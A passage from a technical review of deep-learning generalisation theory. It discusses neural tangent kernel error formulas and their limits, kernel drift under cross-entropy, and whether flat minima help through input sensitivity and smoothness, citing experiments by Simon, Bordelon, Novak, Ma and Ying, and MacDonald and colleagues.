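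Simon and colleagues prove that, for any complete set of orthogonal target functions, the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$ without a penalty and to less than $n$ with one. Raising one eigenvalue can only make its own eigenfunction easier to learn and the others harder, so no kernel works well for every target function.

The error formula is an approximation. Bordelon and colleagues treated the number of examples as continuous and averaged the numerator and denominator of a fraction separately. They reached the same answer with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is also not rigorous here. Simon and colleagues assumed that one could replace the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones.

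With a penalty, the learnabilities add up to less than $n$, and the shortfall determines the generalisation gap. If they add up to half of $n$, the training error is a quarter of the test error. Stopping training early has nearly the same effect as a penalty. Simon and colleagues use this to explain why a network's test error barely depends on the size of its training set early in training, when training time limits what the network has learned. Their curves for kernel regression on MNIST look very much like those of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, although the tasks are different.

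### How well the formula fits networks

Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained with squared loss. When the inputs lie evenly on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the formula implies that a degree-$k$ component of the target starts to be learned at around $d^k/k!$ examples. For $d=30$, this is 30 examples for a linear component, 450 for a quadratic one and 4,500 for a cubic one. A two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and a four-layer network with 500 units per layer both followed the predicted curves closely. The four-layer network learned a quadratic target only after more than 200 examples and made no progress on a quartic one. On 8,000 MNIST images, a trained network's errors agreed with those of kernel regression.

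Simon and colleagues found good agreement for networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, on artificial data and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment the agreement held even when they reduced the width to 20.

These are much closer matches than any flatness measure has achieved, but the formula also uses much more information, including the coefficients of the true target function. For MNIST, Bordelon and colleagues computed these from all 8,000 images and their labels, including those they used for testing. Simon and colleagues call the formula an "omniscient" estimate for this reason. It explains a network's test error, but someone with only a training set would have to estimate its inputs.

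The tests also use fairly small datasets and mostly fully connected networks. Simon and colleagues point to later work in which similar equations matched kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using kernels taken from ResNets. That supports the formula for larger kernels but does not show that the ResNets themselves behave like kernel regression.

### When training changes the kernel

A fixed kernel cannot adapt to the task, so it cannot perform well on some tasks. One example is Wen and colleagues' task of multiplying the first two of 30 inputs. The limiting NTK of a fully connected network treats all 435 pairs of inputs alike, so every pair has the same learnability. With 100 examples, the total learnability cannot exceed 100, so each pair's is at most 0.23. A bound proved by Simon and colleagues then implies an average test error of at least $(1-0.23)^2$, or 0.59, compared with 1 for always answering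 zero. Yet Wen and colleagues' networks without biases did generalise, which a fixed kernel of this kind cannot explain.

Li and colleagues describe a more general version of this barrier. On a sphere in high dimension $d$, kernel regression with about $d^{1.5}$ examples learns the linear part of the target and essentially nothing of higher degree. They argue that how well a kernel learns depends on its alignment with the target, meaning how much of the target lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. A network can improve this alignment by changing its features during training, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

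They list other mismatches with practice. When the input dimension is fixed and the labels are noisy, kernel regression that fits the data exactly does not generalise well, whereas real networks often fit noisy data and still generalise well. Another problem is the random function that an untrained network computes. Theorists usually remove it by choosing starting weights that make the initial output zero. With ordinary random weights, the test error of a wide network in the fixed-kernel regime falls only as $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension, however smooth the target is. Halving the error then takes about 20 times as much data in 10 dimensions, and about 22 billion times as much in 100.

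Whether the kernel changes depends partly on how the network scales its output. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ with dividing it by $m$ and raising the step size to compensate, which is called the mean-field scaling. In their example, the target is built from two directions in the input space. The hidden units stay close to their starting weights under the first scaling, but under the second they move far from those weights and line up with the two directions. Very wide networks can therefore learn features if the scaling allows each unit to move.

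One could use the kernel after training, as Wilson and colleagues do, which contains the features the network has learned. But this kernel also depends on the training labels, and the error formula assumes a kernel chosen independently of the training data. A kernel that reflects memorised labels could look perfectly aligned with them.

### Classification with cross-entropy

The fixed-kernel theory has a separate problem with the loss that most classifiers use. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that, under cross-entropy, a network of any finite width eventually departs from its fixed-kernel limit. They do this by contradiction:

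1. Suppose the kernel stays close to its limit throughout training. On distinct training inputs that limit has only positive eigenvalues, so the actual kernel's eigenvalues stay above some positive number.
2. Training then drives the loss towards zero, and with cross-entropy this happens only if every output on the training set grows without bound.
3. Such outputs require ever larger weights, which make $J$ and the kernel grow without bound too. This contradicts the assumption.

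The two-weight network illustrates the last step. On the input 1, its output is $ab$ and its kernel is $a^2+b^2$, which is always at least $2ab$. An output of 10 therefore requires a kernel of at least 20, whereas a network that fits a target of 1 with squared loss can have a kernel of 2.

The theorem shows that at some time, for some pair of inputs, the actual kernel differs from the limit by at least $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue on the training set. This guaranteed difference can be tiny. Since $\lambda_0$ is no larger than the average of $K(x,x)$, with 1,000 training examples it is at most one two-millionth of that average. The result matters because the guaranteed difference does not shrink as the network gets wider.

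The experiments show larger changes. Yu and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 units per layer on six points around a circle with alternating labels, and its kernel kept changing throughout training. The kernel also kept changing at three selected points when they trained a smaller network to separate odd from even MNIST digits for 100,000 epochs, far longer than usual. They have not proved that the kernel grows to infinity.

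Yu and colleagues conclude that NTK theory does not apply to classification. That is too strong for short training runs, because they acknowledge that the kernel of a wide network stays close to its limit early on. But their result counts against the post's second premise, because the choice of loss determines whether a fixed kernel can describe all of training, even though the derivatives of the loss contain no information about the network's architecture.

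### The kernel also depends on the parametrisation

Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection to sharpness also applies to the kernel, because of the shared eigenvalues. In the two-weight network, the kernel at $x=1$ is 2 for the weights $(1,1)$ and 100.01 for the weights $(10,\,0.1)$, which compute the same function.

The objection is less damaging here because the kernel describes training, which does depend on the parametrisation. If both networks train on a new target, a small gradient step moves the second network's output 50 times as far as the first's.

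The parametrisation can change which solution training finds. In the linear example, suppose we write the first weight as $w_1=10u$ and train $u$ instead of $w_1$. At the training input, the Jacobian becomes $(20,1)$ and the kernel value becomes 401. Starting from zero, gradient descent now reaches $w_1=2.49$ and $w_2=0.01$, so the prediction on $(1,0)$ is 2.49 instead of 2. The new kernel gives the same prediction, $\tfrac{200}{401}\times5$, while the original kernel, which ignores the change of coordinates, would still give 2.

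A flatness measure is supposed to predict a finished network's test error, which does not depend on the coordinates used for its weights. The kernel, however, only has to describe what gradient descent will do from a given starting point, in the coordinates that gradient descent uses. The plain kernel therefore does not describe training with Adam, which scales each weight's step separately.

This defence does not cover every use of the kernel. Ranking trained networks by the size of their kernels compares the same eigenvalues as ranking them by the Hessian, and rescaling the weights can change the ranking in the same way.

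## Sensitivity to inputs: the other Jacobian

Rescaling the weights changes the Hessian and the neural tangent kernel because both are built from derivatives with respect to the weights. Derivatives with respect to the inputs avoid this problem. They form the input Jacobian, which has a row for each output and a column for each input number. In the one-layer model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the derivative with respect to the weights is $x$, which determines how far the output moves when training adjusts the weights. The derivative with respect to the input is $w$, which determines how far the output moves when the input changes, for example when a few pixels get brighter.

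In the two-weight network $f(x)=b\,\mathrm{relu}(ax)$, the solutions $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ have very different curvatures, but for positive inputs the slope with respect to $x$ is $ab=1$ for both. Weight settings that compute the same function always have the same input Jacobian, because the Jacobian is a derivative of that function. Its size depends on the units of the inputs, but those are normally the same for every network in a comparison.

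This suggests a simple explanation for the successes of flatness. Networks at flat minima may tend to compute functions that change slowly with the input, and this smoothness, rather than flatness itself, may help them on new data.

### Sensitivity near the data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran an early large-scale test in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained fully connected networks on four sets of small images. In the largest experiment, they chose the width, depth, activation function, optimiser and other settings at random for 335,671 networks. They mostly analysed networks that classified every training image correctly, of which there were 2,160 on CIFAR-10.

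They measured sensitivity, without needing labels, by differentiating the predicted probabilities with respect to the pixels, taking the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, and averaging over test images. To compare sensitivity near the data and away from it, they followed ellipses through image space. Sensitivity stayed uniform along random ellipses, which pass nowhere near real digits. Along an ellipse through three MNIST training digits, it dropped sharply near each digit, so a trained network can be smooth around its data without being smooth everywhere.

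Novak and colleagues then compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Correct labels, data augmentation, ReLU activations and small batches were each associated with a smaller generalisation gap and lower sensitivity than their alternatives. Sensitivity also correlated with the gap across networks with many different settings, on every dataset.

Confidence complicates this measure too. If $s$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, its derivative with respect to the input is roughly proportional to $s(1-s)$, the same factor that flattens the loss of a confident classifier. This factor is small whenever the network is confident, even if it is wrong. Some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The average over test images therefore partly measures how often a network is unsure about new images,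 which would be related to its error rate even if smoothness didn't matter.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) found a much weaker relationship in convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian norm of the probabilities had a correlation of 0.116 with test loss. The correlation was 0.414 for the Jacobian norm of the raw class scores, before the softmax, and 0.648 for how much those scores changed when random noise was added to the images. Novak and colleagues had found the raw scores less predictive than the probabilities. The choice of test loss may explain some of the difference, because a more confident network has larger scores, which respond more strongly to noise, and its mistakes add more to the loss.

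*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports similar evidence from text. Models more sensitive to changes in individual words had larger generalisation gaps on SST, a text-classification dataset.

### From weights to inputs in the first layer

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, showed how flatness can limit sensitivity to inputs. Their argument uses the fact that the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix:

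1. Let $W_1$ be the first layer's weights. The rest of the network receives only the product $W_1x$.
2. Moving the input by a small $\delta$ changes this product by $W_1\delta$. Changing the weights by $W_1\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ has exactly the same effect.
3. The size of that weight change is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$.
4. If the output hardly responds to small weight changes, it can therefore hardly respond to small input changes, provided $W_1$ is not too large and $x$ is not too small.

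At an interpolating minimum with squared loss, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. This gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The two-weight network shows how much depends on the first layer's weights. Its training input is 1, so the bound is $a^2(a^2+b^2)$:

| Weights $(a,b)$ | Actual squared slope | Trace | Bound |
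|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 10,001 |
| (0.1, 10) | 1 | 100.01 | 1.0001 |

Two equally sharp solutions have very different bounds on input sensitivity, and the bound is tightest at one of them. Flatness therefore limits sensitivity only if something also keeps the first-layer weights small.

Ma and Ying reply that gradient descent tends to keep the layers balanced. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the first layer's norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 and then levelled off. The average gradients with respect to weights and inputs were strongly correlated across batch sizes and step sizes. However, *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that larger step sizes produced larger weights in every layer, with the biggest increase in the input layer. Since larger steps usually lower the sharpness, the two factors in the bound can move in opposite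 directions.

The first layer is also essential to the argument. Opazo repaired the robustness certificate based on last-layer flatness, but the repaired certificate bounds only the effect of changes to the last layer's features. Applying it to images requires a separate bound on how quickly those features change with the input.

To get from low sensitivity to good predictions, Ma and Ying assume that most test inputs lie within $\delta$ of a training input. A low trace limits only the average squared slope, and one example out of $n$ can have a squared slope $n$ times the average. With flatness alone, the error bound is therefore of order $n\delta^2$. If the data fill ten dimensions, $\delta^2$ shrinks only as about $n^{-0.2}$, so the bound gets worse as data are added. Their main theorem avoids this by also assuming that the minimum is stable under small-batch noise, a condition that controls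 higher moments of the gradients. The theorem therefore explains why small-batch training generalises better than it explains why flat minima do.

### Deeper layers and other losses

Ma and Ying's result applies only at a perfect fit with squared loss. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) wanted a link between sharpness and sensitivity to inputs that would hold throughout training and with cross-entropy. They started from a matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton matrix and can be written as a sum with one term per layer. Each term contains the input Jacobians of all the later layers. They therefore assumed that, under certain conditions, greater sensitivity to inputs makes the loss sharper, and that reducing sharpness reduces sensitivity.

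They call this an ansatz, an assumption they do not prove, and use it to explain progressive sharpening. If two training inputs are 0.1 apart and have targets 0 and 1, a function that fits both must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere between them. An untrained network is usually much smoother than that, so training has to raise its sensitivity and, by the ansatz, its sharpness. Label smoothing, which brings the targets closer, reduced the growth of both in their full-batch experiments.

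MacDonald and colleagues' generalisation theorem doesn't need the ansatz. Suppose a network fits its training data exactly, and every new input lies within 0.01 of a training input. If the true function has a slope of at most 2 and the network a slope of at most 3, their outputs on a new input can differ by at most $0.01\times(2+3)=0.05$. The theorem estimates the network's largest slope from its input Jacobian at the training points, plus a term for how much the Jacobian varies around them. In high dimensions, the distance to the nearest training input shrinks slowly as data is added. Halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data, ignoring a logarithmic factor. MacDonald and colleagues did not calculate the bound for any real network.

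The ansatz can fail with cross-entropy because confident predictions can flatten the loss without making the function smooth. A ResNet-18 trained without weight decay had almost no sharpness, but its sensitivity and generalisation gap were relatively large. Weight decay made it sharper and less sensitive, which would explain why Granziol's sharper networks generalised better. The ansatz can also fail when the data are rescaled. When MacDonald and colleagues shrank all the inputs to a small network, its sensitivity grew more during training but its sharpness grew less, because the features entering each layer were smaller.

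The first layer causes a further exception, since its own input Jacobian does not appear in the sum. In the one-layer model, the squared-loss Hessian depends on $x$ and not on $w$, so flatness carries no information about sensitivity. MacDonald and colleagues examined this with four-layer networks that fitted eight points, using either ReLU or a bell-shaped Gaussian activation. Different starting weights led to smooth or jagged curves through the points. The averages over ten runs were:

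| Activation and fit | Jacobian norm | Sharpness | First-layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, jagged | 122 | 14,200 | 9.6 |
| ReLU, smooth | 43 | 9,900 | 9.6 |
| Gaussian, jagged | 327 | 13,500 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian, smooth | 84 | 18,400 | 0.56 |

With Gaussian activations, the smooth fits were sharper, though results varied a lot between runs. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the tiny first-layer weights forced the later layers to be more sensitive. Multiplying the sharpness by the squared first-layer norm, much as in Ma and Ying's bound, ranks both pairs correctly, with the product about 1.4 times lower for the smooth ReLU fits and about 190 times lower for the smooth Gaussian ones.

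### Is flatness a stand-in for smoothness?

The best support for this idea comes from experiments that changed how networks were trained. MacDonald and colleagues varied the strength of label smoothing, data augmentation, SAM and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Strengthening any of the four lowered the input Jacobian, at least initially, but only SAM also lowered sharpness. The generalisation gap followed the Jacobian more closely than it followed sharpness. In another experiment, they penalised the input Jacobian directly, and stronger penalties reduced both sensitivity and the gap.

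A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) describes a penalty designed to keep a model's output stable when its input is noisy. The penalty cut the training time needed to generalise by about 35% on synthetic tasks such as modular addition, and by 75% on next-token prediction.

These results show that smoothness can help without flatness, but testing whether flatness helps *only* through smoothness would require changing sharpness while holding sensitivity fixed. With ResNet-18 and the largest step size, bigger batches lowered the Jacobian norm but the generalisation gap grew, when it should have shrunk. MacDonald and colleagues attribute this to greater variation in the Jacobian between training points. Their explanation is hard to refute because they did not measure that variation and they allow several exceptions.

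Low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee good predictions. A constant function has zero sensitivity and nearly equal training and test losses, but it is useless. The theorem excludes it by requiring the network to fit the training data, but that requirement is not enough if one measures sensitivity only at the training points. A rule that gives every input the label of its nearest training example can fit any labels, including random ones, and its input Jacobian is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between regions. The theorem's variation term rules out this kind of function, so omitting that term from the measurements is a serious flaw.

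*Neural Expansion* (2026) combines sensitivity with the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest. If the scores are roughly linear near an input, the input can move in a given direction by at least the margin divided by the sensitivity in that direction before the prediction changes. A constant classifier with zero margin does not score well on this measure. Multiplying all the scores by five leaves the ratio unchanged, which removes the simplest effect of confidence.

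Over ten epochs of training on MNIST, the average distance had a correlation of 0.99 with test accuracy. This is weak evidence, because almost anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. It is more informative that, between the first epoch and the fiftieth, the distance grew in directions where the network was insensitive and shrank in the few where it was most sensitive, so training had not made the network smoother in every direction.

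Some tasks require sensitivity in many directions. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) proposes that image models need it to represent which features belong together. Parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is a more extreme case because changing any bit changes the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) reports that transformers trained on parity reached sharper minima as the strings got longer. When transformers learned other functions from only some of the possible strings, their preference for smoothness led them to fill in the rest with functions less sensitive than the true ones. Novak and colleagues had warned against extending their findings from image classification to tasks such as weather forecasting, where there may be no reason to expect the right answer to stay the same when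 the input changes slightly.
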